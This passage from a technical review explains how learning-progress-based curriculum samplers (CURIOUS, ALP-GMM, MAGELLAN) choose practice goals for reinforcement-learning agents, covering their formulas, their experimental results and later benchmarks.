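A single neural network learns all the modules. Its input is the state of the scene, the current goal and a code for the current module, with zeros in place of the other modules' goals. The division into modules was essential. The researchers also trained a network on one undivided goal space, in which every goal combined the demands of all modules. The agent would have had to hold its gripper at one point while placing a cube at another, so it never succeeded and learned nothing. Training a separate network for each module worked, but took about 450,000 episodes, compared with about 250,000 for the shared network.

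The sampler treats the modules as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, with absolute progress as the payout. In one episode out of ten, the agent tests itself on a random module without the random variation it normally adds to its actions. Its competence on a module is the success rate over the last 300 such tests, and LP is the difference between this rate and the rate over the 300 tests before. With N modules, the now familiar mixture of uniform and ALP-based choice gives module *i* the probability

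P(*i*) = ε ÷ N + (1 − ε) × |LP<sub>i</sub>| ÷ Σ |LP<sub>j</sub>|

where ε, the share of uniform choice, was 0.4. Unlike SAGG-RIAC, CURIOUS does not subtract the lowest value, so even a module with little progress keeps its proportional share. Once it has a module, the agent draws a goal from it uniformly.

The algorithm also uses these probabilities to decide how much the network trains on each module. The network learns from stored experience, much of which the algorithm relabels as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, possibly from a different module. A module with a probability of 0.5 therefore supplies half of the training examples as well as its share of practice. According to Colas and colleagues, this use of learning progress was new, although an earlier system, MACOB, had already used learning progress to choose modules for practice.

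The formula doesn't include the scene in front of the robot, so the probability of choosing Stack is the same whether the two cubes lie side by side or at opposite ends of the table. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) cites learning progress as an example of selection that depends only on how learning is going, not on the current state of the world.

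### Distracting modules, forgetting and a faulty sensor

In five runs that Colas and colleagues plotted, the agent always learned Reach first and Push second. After that, it sometimes learned Pick and Place first, sometimes Stack, and sometimes both at once. A few lucky successes on one of these modules raised its LP, so the agent practiced it more, had more successes, and stayed with it.

To test the effect of the sampler, the researchers compared CURIOUS with a version that chose modules at random, both for practice and for training on stored experience. They added zero, four or seven distracting modules, in which the agent had to push cubes that were out of its reach and moved at random. Over ten runs in each condition, CURIOUS's advantage on the achievable goals grew with the number of distracting modules. We would expect this from the formula. With seven distracting modules and four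 achievable ones, random choice devotes 64% of practice to impossible modules. If those modules show no progress at all, CURIOUS devotes 0.4 × 7/11, or about 25%, to them.

In one run of CURIOUS, the agent's competence on Pick and Place fell after about 80,000 episodes, while it was training on other modules. The fall raised the module's absolute LP, and the agent returned to it. This is how the mechanism should work, but a single run does not show that it beats random choice. The researchers could not trigger such forgetting on demand, so they simulated a sensor fault instead. After about 237,500 episodes, the agent began to perceive one cube 0.05 units away from its true position, a shift as large as the margin of error for a successful push. Average success over four modules fell by about a quarter. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, significantly faster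 than random choice, which took 78,000 (p < 0.0001).

The sensor experiment is good evidence that CURIOUS responds to a sudden loss of competence, but weaker evidence about ordinary forgetting, which has a different cause and is often gradual. Neither experiment compared absolute with signed progress, so we can only infer the effect of using the absolute value from how the sampler works. We also cannot tell how much of the faster recovery came from extra practice and how much from extra training on stored experience, because CURIOUS changed both at once.

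### Boxes or modules

Both systems average over a group of goals, so they can miss differences within the group. If the arm in CURIOUS were improving at pushes to the left and getting worse at pushes to the right by the same amount, the LP of Push would be zero. SAGG-RIAC could separate the two sides with a cut if it had enough attempts to detect the difference, but the amount of data this flexibility requires rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Boxes also require a common set of coordinates in which neighbouring goals are about equally hard, and no natural axis runs from Push to Stack.

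The designers of CURIOUS grouped the goals into modules, so the sampler could pool attempts at related goals from the first episode. For the achievable modules, they also limited the goal space to points within reach. On the reaching arm, SAGG-RIAC did much of this work itself. The sampler in CURIOUS only had to learn which of a handful of modules to practice. The conference abstract of *CURIOUS* describes agents that "must set their own tasks", but the tasks in the experiments were these same modules.

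Colas and colleagues called the hand-made modules a scaffold for their experiments and hoped that later agents would construct their own. They also suggested running SAGG-RIAC inside each module instead of drawing goals uniformly. CURIOUS's moving averages reacted slowly, so the agent tended to stay too long with modules it had mastered and to move late to newly learnable ones. In quick tests CURIOUS coped with at least ten achievable modules, but they expected it to fail with many more. Gaven and colleagues later objected that earlier methods either struggle in large goal spaces or depend on expert-defined categories. The first objection could be made against SAGG-RIAC and the second against CURIOUS.

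## How does ALP-GMM choose the next task?

*Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) introduced ALP-GMM, short for Absolute Learning Progress – Gaussian Mixture Model, to train simulated walkers on obstacle courses. ALP-GMM forms its groups of goals from recent data and replaces them all every 250 episodes. SAGG-RIAC, by contrast, can only group goals into boxes that line up with the axes of the goal space, and CURIOUS needs people to define its groups.

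A task in Stump Tracks, the simpler of the two settings, consists of two numbers, the average height of the stumps and the distance between them. A program then builds the track, varying each stump's height at random around the average, so the walker never meets exactly the same track twice.

### From a reward to the next task

The first 250 tasks are random. After every episode, the algorithm searches its whole record for the earlier task whose numbers are closest to those of the new one, and computes

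alp = | *r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub> |

where *r* is the total reward for an episode. If the walker earns 180 points on a track with stumps 0.8 units high, and it earned 60 on the most similar earlier track, the new task gets an ALP of 120.

Every 250 episodes, the algorithm uses these values to update the sampler:

1. It takes the 250 most recent tasks, each with its ALP.
2. It fits nine Gaussian mixtures to them, with 2, 3 and so on up to 10 components.
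3. It keeps the mixture with the best score on Akaike's information criterion.
4. For 80% of the next 250 tasks, it picks a component with a probability proportional to its mean ALP and draws a task from it. The other 20% are random tasks from the whole space.

A Gaussian in several dimensions is a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and thins out in all directions. Unlike a box, it can be stretched or tilted. A mixture describes the data as several such clouds, which may overlap. On Stump Tracks the clouds have three dimensions (height, spacing and ALP), so fitting tends to put tasks in the same cloud if they are similar in both layout and progress.

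More clouds always allow a closer fit, even to accidents in the data. Akaike's criterion sets a price on them:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the mixture, *L* is the likelihood it gives to the data, and lower scores are better. A cloud in three dimensions needs three quantities for its centre, six for its shape and one for its share of the data. Each extra cloud therefore adds ten to *k* and lowers the score only if it raises ln *L* by more than 10.

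If the chosen mixture has three clouds with mean ALPs of 120, 60 and 20, they receive 48%, 24% and 8% of the draws, however many tasks each contains. This is the same bandit idea as in CURIOUS, except that the bandit chooses among clouds that change throughout training.

ALP-GMM fits its Gaussian clouds to only the 250 most recent tasks, so the sampler can move quickly to a new area. It searches the entire run for the closest earlier task, so slow progress over thousands of episodes can still show up. However, the formula ignores the earlier task's age, and in a heavily practised area that task may be only a few episodes old.

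### How luck can look like progress

ALP-GMM compares the rewards from two single episodes. These rewards vary even if the walker's ability has not changed, because the stumps differ from track to track and the learning algorithm adds randomness to the walker's actions.

Suppose a walker earns 250 points when it crosses one kind of track and nothing when it falls early, and its success rate has long stayed at 50%. Two episodes on that kind of track then differ by 250 points half the time, so the average ALP is 125. On a second kind of track, its reward has risen reliably from 100 to 150, so the ALP is 50. If each kind of track forms one cloud, the first kind gets 71% of the draws that depend on ALP, even though the walker is making no progress on it.

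Collecting more episodes does not correct this. SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS combine many scores before taking the absolute value, so chance rises and falls increasingly cancel out. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so the mean for the stuck track stays near 125. The mixture can also increase the error. Half the ALP values on that track are 0 and half are 250, so the best fit may be two clouds in the same place. ALP-GMM then weights the high-value cloud separately, which raises the track's share to 83%.

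With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, we can calculate the effect exactly. If the success rate was *p* at the time of the earlier task and is *q* now, then

average ALP = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

With pass-or-fail rewards, a task whose success rate has risen from 0 to 0.5 has an average ALP of 0.5, and so does a task whose success rate has stayed at 0.5. Portelas and colleagues criticise samplers based on intermediate difficulty for getting stuck on such plateaus, but ALP-GMM shares much of this weakness in the pass-or-fail setting. The walkers' rewards are more gradual because they earn points for distance covered, but they also lose 100 points for falling.

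The earlier task is also a different task, so a difference in difficulty between the two can count as progress. The closest of 250 random points is typically about 3% of a side away in a two-dimensional space but more than half a side away in twelve dimensions, where the comparison is a much weaker measure of learning.

Portelas and colleagues compared ALP-GMM with Covar-GMM, an earlier, related method from a 2014 model of how infants learn to vocalise. Covar-GMM fits its clouds to the task numbers, reward and time of each episode, and favours clouds in which reward rises with time. It uses all the rewards in a cloud to find this trend, so chance has less influence. But it ignores falling rewards and detects only progress made within the latest 250 episodes.

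### A teacher with a black-box student

Portelas and colleagues call ALP-GMM a teacher and the walker its student. The teacher treats the student as a black box, with no access to its network, learning algorithm or sensory input, and receives only the reward for each task it sets. ALP-GMM therefore chooses tasks from outside the student, which matters for any claim that the student authors its own goals.

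The teacher's objective is to maximise

∫ *w*<sub>p</sub> *c*<sub>p</sub> d*p*

where *p* is a point in the task space, *c*<sub>p</sub> is the student's competence there at the end of training, and *w*<sub>p</sub> is that point's weight. The weights would allow a designer to give priority to difficult tracks, but the researchers set them all to 1. None of the steps in ALP-GMM uses *w*<sub>p</sub>. As *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) observes, methods like ALP-GMM generally assume that someone has defined the target distribution of tasks in advance. On Stump Tracks, that distribution is uniform over the heights and spacings the experimenters allowed.

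ALP-GMM samples what Portelas and colleagues call "environments", which are tasks that differ in their surroundings. They reserve "goals" for tasks that differ only in their reward function, such as reaching different points in a maze. The walker has the same aim on every track, which is to move forward without wasting effort. Its inputs are distance readings, joint angles, speeds and foot contacts, but not the numbers that the teacher chose, so its policy is not goal-conditioned in the way the policy in CURIOUS is.

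ALP-GMM would work equally well if the numbers it samples described goals. The researchers suggest running a separate ALP-GMM in each goal space that an agent discovers for itself.

### The walking experiments

The students had one of three bodies: a standard two-legged walker, a version with legs half as long, or a larger quadruped. All learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. To measure mastery, the experimenters tested each student on 50 kinds of track drawn uniformly from the task space and counted those on which it earned more than 230 points. On Stump Tracks, they ran each condition with 32 random seeds.

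They compared ALP-GMM with Covar-GMM, random sampling and RIAC, a forerunner of SAGG-RIAC which splits the space into boxes. They also built a curriculum by hand, Oracle, which draws tasks from a small window. The window starts over the easiest tracks and moves towards harder ones whenever the average reward for the last 50 tasks exceeds 230.

For the standard walker, they also raised the maximum stump height in training from 3 to 4 and then 5, which added more impossible tracks. The test stayed the same. The table gives the average percentage of test tracks mastered after 20 million steps.

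| Sampler | Heights up to 3 | Heights up to 4 | Heights up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

ALP-GMM kept its lead of about 21 points over random sampling, while RIAC's lead shrank from 14 points to 8. ALP-GMM's decline was not statistically significant, although its results varied more from run to run in the widest space. With heights up to 3, Oracle led the other methods for the first 10 million steps. Its window then reached tracks the student could not master and stayed there, the student forgot easier ones, and ALP-GMM finished significantly higher.

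The second setting, Hexagon Tracks, is defined by twelve numbers, ten that shape the obstacles and two that only change their colour. After 80 million steps, quadrupeds trained with ALP-GMM had mastered 80% of the test tracks on average, compared with 68% for Oracle (p < 0.02), although Oracle was again well ahead early on. Of the 25 students trained with random sampling, 16 could not master any test track at the end, although each of them had mastered some earlier. All 32 students trained with ALP-GMM could still master at least one. ALP-GMM evidently worked despite the poor comparisons between distant tasks in twelve dimensions.

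With short-legged walkers on Stump Tracks, however, Oracle did better than ALP-GMM. Oracle reached more than 20%, while ALP-GMM averaged 14.9% and ended at zero in 13 of its 32 runs. Most tracks were impossible for these students, and Oracle started on the easy ones because its designers knew where they were. With quadrupeds, random sampling did as well as ALP-GMM, and both led to mastery of nearly all the test tracks. Choosing tasks selectively helps little when a student can learn almost anything in the space.

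Portelas and colleagues also simulated learning in a grid of cells with fixed rules. Rewards in an open cell rose with practice, and 75 attempts there opened the neighbouring cells. In this simulation, which had no noise or forgetting, Covar-GMM usually did better than ALP-GMM. ALP-GMM usually did better with the walkers, which forgot and had noisy rewards. ALP-GMM's ability to detect losses and its longer memory therefore seem to have helped it more than the noise hurt it, though the experiments did not test the two features separately.

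In the follow-up *Trying Again Instead of Trying Longer*, Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020) examined how much searching for the right tasks holds back learning. They trained a student with ALP-GMM for 10 million steps, saved the clouds with high ALP, and used them to train a new network from scratch for another 10 million steps. The best of six variants raised short-legged walkers to 19.0%, compared with 10.2% for an uninterrupted ALP-GMM run of 20 million steps and 20.1% for Oracle, the hand-made curriculum. Providing information about where progress was possible thus closed much of the gap to Oracle. Using 10% random tasks also worked better than using 20%.

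### Benchmarks since 2019

*TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark that compares seven teachers with random sampling. Five of its tests modify Stump Tracks to make a particular difficulty more severe. The results below are the percentages of test tracks mastered when the teachers had no information about which tracks were easy.

| Difficulty | Random | ALP-GMM | Best other teacher |
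|---|---|---|---|
| Most tracks impossible | 18.0 | 43.5 | 31.2 (Covar-GMM) |
| Half the tracks trivial | 18.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 (Covar-GMM) |
| Student's network reset twice | 27.8 | 41.6 | 34.3 (RIAC) |
| Easy and hard tracks scattered | 30.3 | 44.2 | 38.3 (RIAC) |
| Different bodies and learning algorithms | 22.3 | 31.3 | 32.1 (Covar-GMM) |

The best alternative to ALP-GMM in every row also uses learning progress. GoalGAN, which targets intermediate difficulty, did worse than random sampling when the student's network was reset, because its stock of suitable tasks was then out of date. When the teachers were given the location of easy tracks, some of them caught up with ALP-GMM, and GoalGAN slightly outperformed it in the test with many trivial tracks, by 45.6% to 44.3%.

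The benchmark's hardest test, Parkour, has uneven ground, water and objects to climb, and the teacher is given no information about whether its student is a walker, a fish or a chimpanzee. ALP-GMM had the highest overall average, 26.4%, against 16.9% for random sampling. But its chimpanzees mastered only 0.4% of their test tracks, and no teacher got them above 1%. Climbing was learnable, since random sampling in an easier version of the task space reached more than 6% in half the training time. The teachers failed to find the feasible tasks, and a student that makes no progress gives a progress-based teacher almost no signal for choosing the next one. Romac and Portelas share a research group, and the five tests are based on the setting for which ALP-GMM was designed, so other environments provide a more independent check.

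Much of the later competition comes from *unsupervised environment design*, in which a teacher creates or selects levels for a student. Many of these teachers aim for high regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they approximate regret. MaxMC replaces the best possible return with the highest return the student has achieved on the level, while PVL favors levels where the student does better than expected. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes PVL as a poor match for regret.

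A simpler alternative is learnability:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the student's success rate on a level. It is zero for impossible and mastered levels and highest at a success rate of 0.5. It is also exactly half the average ALP that ALP-GMM would record, purely by chance, on a pass-or-fail task with a steady success rate. Some of what looks like an error in ALP-GMM is therefore a rough measure of learnability, which may help to explain why the noise does not ruin the method.

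In *No Regrets (2024)*, a teacher that sampled levels by learnability trained simulated robots to navigate. Their average success was about the same as with regret-based teachers, but they did better on the levels that were hardest for them. A teacher that used the exact failure rate, 1 − *p*, did equally well when given only solvable levels. When impossible levels were included, it favoured them and performed poorly. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability, partly because PVL and MaxMC correlate poorly with it.

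Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, made what they describe as the first direct comparison of learning progress with these newer methods on a shared benchmark. Their progress-based sampler was not ALP-GMM but a method first used in Minecraft, which takes the absolute difference between a fast and a slow moving average of the success rate. They tuned every method separately for each of four game environments:

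- In Crafter, a survival game in which about 90% of the tasks were impossible, random sampling taught the agent almost nothing. Learning progress helped, but learnability did significantly better.
- In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, learning progress did worse than random sampling and learnability about equalled it. Only Prioritized Level Replay, which returns to levels where the agent's predictions of its own return are most wrong, beat random sampling.
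- In NetHack, a long dungeon game, both success-based methods sped up early learning but ended below random sampling.
- In Neural MMO, a world with 128 agents, no automatic method clearly improved on random sampling.

Learnability did at least as well as learning progress in all four. The result is less informative about ALP-GMM, partly because most of these curricula chose among level seeds, the arbitrary numbers a game uses to generate its levels. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels, so a method that compares each task with its closest neighbour would get no useful information from the comparison. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that most curricula perform poorly outside the environments where they were first tested.

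ALP-GMM is still used as a baseline in 2026, for example in the grid worlds of *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026). Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, tested it on a car-racing game and a two-legged walker, with five seeds each. In the racing game it earned an average reward of 508, less than random sampling (557) and a hand-made curriculum (617). On the walker, the three scored almost the same, at 116, 111 and 117 respectively. The rewards varied widely, and training lasted only a million steps, so ALP-GMM had far less time than in 2019 to find where progress was possible. Unlike Oracle, Ray's hand-made curriculum kept the easy tracks in the mix as it added harder ones, which probably helped it.

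## How does MAGELLAN predict progress on goals it has hardly tried?

ALP-GMM compares each new task with the earlier task whose numerical parameters are closest. Goals expressed in language have no such parameters. "Grow lion" and "grow desk" differ by one word, but an agent can learn only the first.

Keeping a separate record for every goal does not work either when there are many goals. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes attempts each goal 20 times on average, but a sampler that compares two windows of 50 attempts needs 100 attempts per goal. Separate records also don't reflect transfer between goals. If practice at growing carrots makes the agent better at growing tomatoes, the record for tomatoes stays the same until the agent tries growing them.

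Regularly testing the agent on every goal would detect the transfer, but it would take many extra episodes. With 25,000 goals, one test attempt per goal after every 1,000 training episodes requires 25 test episodes for each training episode. MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven and colleagues, avoids these tests by training a language model to predict the agent's success from the text of a goal.

### Measuring every goal in Minecraft

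Measuring each goal separately can work well when there are only about a hundred goals. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. The items range from dirt to diamonds, and many require tools that the agent has to make first.

For each item, their sampler keeps a fast and a slow moving average of the success rate and takes the difference as learning progress. Before subtracting, it passes both averages through the function

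f(*p*) = 0.9*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.1)

This function magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.02. This builds in a preference of Kanitscheider and colleagues, who wanted the agent to obtain many items occasionally rather than a few reliably. They counted an item as learned once its success rate passed 5%. The sampler then makes about 90% of its draws from roughly the fifth of the items with the most progress on this adjusted scale.

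With random sampling, the agent learned 17 items. Adding a bonus reward for collecting any item on the list, even one the agent had not been asked for, raised this to 43. Restricting the bonus to items the agent could not yet reliably obtain raised the total to about 70, and replacing random sampling with the progress-based sampler raised it to 82. The sampler therefore added about 12 items, fewer than either change to the reward.

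The researchers also compared absolute with signed progress, a comparison missing from the CURIOUS experiments. With signed progress, the agent learned up to 79 items but repeatedly forgot and relearned many of them. When it improved at collecting saplings, for example, the sampler kept it on the surface, where it got better at obtaining other surface items and forgot how to obtain underground ones. With absolute progress, the decline led to more practice underground, and the cycles did not appear. The researchers plotted only one run per condition because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they reported little variation between runs.

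Gaven and colleagues class the sampler by Kanitscheider and colleagues among the methods that regularly re-evaluate every goal. Kanitscheider and colleagues expected the work of estimating progress accurately to become a problem with many more tasks. One remedy they proposed was function approximation, which trains a function to estimate progress across the whole task space, as MAGELLAN does.

### From the text of a goal to a probability of practice

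Gaven and colleagues built Little-Zoo, a text-based world, to test MAGELLAN. Each goal consists of an instruction and the objects present at the start, such as "grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent has to water the seed, feed the grown carrot to the cow and feed the grown cow to the lion. The same instruction is impossible if the scene has no water.

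MAGELLAN's goals include the scene, so it can predict a high probability of success for an instruction in one scene and a low probability for the same instruction in another. This avoids a problem that arose in Minecraft, where the agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If a fifth of episodes started there, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 20% of the time.

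The method works as follows:

1. A language model processes the text of goal *g*, including the scene, and produces a list of numbers that represents it. A small output network with 128 units converts this list into a predicted probability of success, C(*g*).
2. After each episode, the system stores the goal and the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. It keeps the 5,000 most recent results.
3. At regular intervals, it trains the language model and the output network on samples of these results, with more weight on recent ones.
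4. After each round of training, it saves a copy of the predictor. It keeps the last 100 copies and uses the oldest to compute ALP(*g*) = | C<sub>now</sub>(*g*) − C<sub>old</sub>(*g*) |.
5. It draws the next goal with a probability proportional to ALP, apart from a share of random draws that starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

The training in step 3 reduces the cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln C(*g*) after a success and −ln(1 − C(*g*)) after a failure. If the predictor gives a goal a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 after a success and only 0.22 after a failure. The average penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the true success rate, so the best prediction for a goal that the agent achieves one time in five is 0.2.

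MAGELLAN uses the same predictor for all goals, so practice on one goal can change its estimates for others. When the agent begins to succeed at growing carrots, training changes weights that also affect the prediction for tomatoes. Suppose an older copy of the predictor gives a tomato goal a 0.1 probability of success and the current one gives it 0.4. The goal then has an ALP of 0.3 even if the agent has never attempted it, whereas a separate record for that goal would still be empty. MAGELLAN calculates this by running the goal's text through both versions of the predictor, so it needs no test episodes.

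MAGELLAN still estimates progress from past changes in the agent's competence, but it extends those estimates to goals that have no history of their own. Neither version predicts how competent the agent will become.

### Why the policy and the predictor have separate adapters

The agent in these experiments is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which chooses among actions such as "go to water" and "grasp". The predictor starts from the same model. To save computation, Gaven and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, for the policy and another for the predictor.

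They compared this arrangement with three alternatives, using eight runs of each:

| Arrangement | Hardest type of goal learned after 500,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Separate adapters for policy and predictor | Growing carnivores |
| One adapter, trained for both purposes | Growing herbivores |
| One adapter, trained only for the policy | Growing herbivores |
| No adapter for the predictor | Growing plants |

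The likely reason is that the two tasks need different representations. A policy has to distinguish situations that require different actions, while a predictor benefits from grouping goals by whether the agent can achieve them. When one adapter was used for both, the predictor came to treat carnivore goals as impossible, and the agent never mastered them.

The last row of the table shows that Flan-T5's original representations of the goals did not help much with predicting this agent's success, even though the model had presumably learned something about lions, cows and carrots from its training text. Before training, the predictor gave all goals a probability of success of around 0.5, and a plot of its representations showed no grouping by type. By the end of the plotted run, the possible goals had separated into types. The impossible ones had separated partly by what was missing from the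 scene, so many goals whose scenes lacked water were close together.

### Learning in Little-Zoo

Little-Zoo has 25 objects: water and six each of furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. Two instructions, "grasp" and "grow", combine with these objects to give about 19.5 million goals, of which 92% are impossible. The experiments use only about 25,000 of these goals, because random exploration of the full space would have taken too long to find goals on which the agent could progress. Of the 25,000, 20,000 are impossible, 4,000 ask the agent to grasp something, 800 to grow a plant, 160 to grow a herbivore and only 32 to grow a carnivore. Growing a carnivore takes at least ten correct actions, and the agent is allowed 15.

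The researchers first checked the predictor's accuracy during 50,000 episodes of training, with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. For reference, they tested the agent 2,048 times on each of five groups of goals after every 1,000 episodes, or about ten test attempts per training episode. MAGELLAN's estimates were about as close to these test results as those of a method that tracked the same groups during practice. Because the researchers compared averages over groups, this check does not measure how accurate the predictions were for individual goals.

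The main experiment used 25,000 goals, 500,000 episodes and eight runs per method. It compared MAGELLAN with uniform sampling and two other samplers based on ALP:

- Online-ALP keeps a separate record for each goal and updates it only when the agent practises that goal.
- EK-Online-ALP uses expert knowledge. It keeps one record for each of five groups, much like the modules in CURIOUS, and draws a group before drawing a goal from it.

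MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. All the methods learned to grasp objects at about the same pace, but they differed on goals that involve growing something. Online-ALP mostly returned to goals it had already drawn, so it tended to stay with one type for a long time before moving on. MAGELLAN began to favour herbivore goals soon after it had favoured plant goals, as we would expect if its estimates generalised to goals it had not tried.

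EK-Online-ALP still learned faster, mainly because its random draws were more useful. MAGELLAN draws its random goals from all 25,000, and four out of five are impossible. When 20% of goals are random, these draws produce a carnivore goal about once in 3,900 episodes. EK-Online-ALP first picks one of its five groups at random, so its random draws produce a carnivore goal about once in 25 episodes. The number of chance attempts matters a great deal because neither method has much progress to follow on carnivore goals until the agent has had some success with them.

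Gaven and colleagues put only achievable goals in four of the expert groups and all the impossible ones in the fifth, so the groups gave EK-Online-ALP information that MAGELLAN had to learn. They expected EK-Online-ALP to fail completely if groups such as "grow carnivore" also included the impossible versions. The comparison therefore shows how close MAGELLAN can come to a sampler whose groups already separate possible goals from impossible ones.

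### Predictions for unseen goals

The researchers set aside a second collection of goals, from the same categories, that the agents did not practise. Throughout training, they compared each method's predicted success rate on these goals with the actual success rate of the agent it had trained. The table gives the average error.

| Category | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
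| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP predicts zero success on any goal it has not practised, so its error on those goals equals its agents' success rate. It scores perfectly on carnivores because its agents never mastered them. The columns also describe different agents, so they differ partly because of what those agents had learned.

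MAGELLAN's mean error was 0.11, but its error was much larger on carnivores, where it overestimated how well the agent's skills would carry over to new goals. EK-Online-ALP made the same mistake, even though it was given each new goal's group. Both methods used success on familiar carnivore goals to predict success on unfamiliar ones.

These are errors in predicted success, but the sampler uses only the *change* in that prediction. If both copies of the predictor overestimate a goal by 0.3, the errors cancel and the ALP is correct. If the overestimate grows from the older copy to the newer one, the ALP includes progress that has not happened. The average errors in the table do not distinguish between these cases.

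### Replacing all the goals

In the last experiment, Gaven and colleagues interrupted the training of one MAGELLAN agent ten times, once every 50,000 episodes. Each time, they replaced all the training goals with the unseen ones and continued for another 50,000 episodes with each of the four samplers, in eight runs per sampler.

The outcome depended on what the agent was learning when the goals changed. When they changed after 150,000 episodes, the agent was improving at carnivore goals. MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as similar, and the agent kept practising that type of goal. MAGELLAN performed better than Online-ALP and uniform sampling, and about as well as EK-Online-ALP. When the goals changed later, the agent had mastered nearly everything. Its success rate then fell with Online-ALP or uniform sampling and did not recover within 50,000 episodes, but it stayed high with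 MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP.

After the first 50,000 episodes, however, MAGELLAN had no such advantage. The agent had mastered grasping and plants but had not yet begun to succeed with herbivores, so its measured ALP was zero for every goal. Knowing which goals were similar did not help, because there was no progress to generalise from. EK-Online-ALP found new areas of progress sooner because of its grouped random draws.

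Pappalardo and colleagues use language models differently to handle this situation. Before training starts, they give a language model descriptions of the tasks, the learner and the training set-up. For each task, they ask it which other tasks the learner would normally need to be competent at before direct practice helped. As the agent's measured success rates change, the sampler uses these answers to estimate which of the tasks with little or no success are now feasible. In Little-Zoo, this method might identify lions as worth trying once the agent can grow cows, even if it has never grown a lion.

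This sampler also favours tasks that the language model expects to help with other tasks. On a set of 256 text goals in Craftax, a survival game, agents using it made substantial progress towards individual targets where agents using ordinary learning progress had made little or none. When the aim was to learn the whole set, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could use skills it had already learned. MAGELLAN learns about the agent from its results, whereas this method relies on general knowledge about tasks. That knowledge is available earlier but may be wrong about the particular agent.

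### Limits and later use

Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small language model in a carefully controlled setting. Little-Zoo particularly suits a method that generalises from text, because its designers grouped the goals into common-sense families. The replacement goals came from those same families, so we do not know how MAGELLAN would perform on an entirely new kind of goal. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so the experiments do not test how well the predictor handles random outcomes.

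*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), which shares six authors with the seven-author MAGELLAN paper, uses MAGELLAN in a more complex agent. The agent was trained in the survival game Crafter, using a larger language model, Mistral 7B. Its upper level chooses a subgoal, such as collecting wood, and its lower level carries it out. MAGELLAN picks the overall goal by estimating the progress on each available goal from the agent's current situation, since placing a table, for example, is much easier if the agent already has wood.

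A second predictor of the same type estimates whether the lower level can achieve each subgoal. Most of the subgoals the system offers to the upper level have a high predicted chance of success, but it occasionally includes others. Like the random draws in MAGELLAN, these exceptions let the system correct predictions that are too low.

In *HERAKLES*, MAGELLAN's developers adapted it to a different game, Crafter, and a larger model, so this is not an independent test of the method. Carta and colleagues used the same sampler for every agent they compared, so the results don't show whether another sampler would have done worse. This version of Crafter also has only 17 goals, few enough to keep a separate record for each. As in Little-Zoo, the goals came from outside the agent, and Carta and colleagues leave adding a goal generator to future work.

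### What "metacognitive" means here

The "MA" in MAGELLAN stands for "metacognitive". In psychology, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It involves monitoring, as when a student realises that she has not understood a chapter, and control, as when she decides to read it again. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curiosity and Metacognition* that MAGELLAN does both, because it tracks what the agent can do and uses the result to select goals. One of them, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, also worked on MAGELLAN.

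The description is reasonable if it refers to these two functions, but it does not imply that the agent examines its own workings. The predictor has its own adapter and learns from goal texts and a record of successes and failures, which an outside observer could also have. In one of the alternative arrangements, the predictor instead used the representation that the policy had learned, and that agent learned less. The policy never receives the predictions when it chooses an action. The predicted competence is the agent's "own" because the predictions are about the success of the same system whose practice they direct.

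MAGELLAN also predicts only whether the agent will succeed. If "grasp bed" and "grow lion" have the same predicted success now, and had the same predicted success in the older copy of the predictor, they have the same ALP and the same chance of selection. Gaven and colleagues judge the agent by its average success over all goals, weighted equally, so they have no need to distinguish between the two. A language model may well contain information about which of these achievements people would care about, but training on successes and failures uses that information only if it helps to predict success.

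## Does the fastest progress pick out the goals worth practising?

Every sampler described so far ranks goals by an estimate of how fast the agent is improving at them. Even if those estimates were perfect, the fastest-improving goal might not be the best one to practise. Pappalardo and colleagues worked out when it is the best choice. Their measure is again the expected weighted sum of final performances, Σ *w*(*m*) *P*(*m*).

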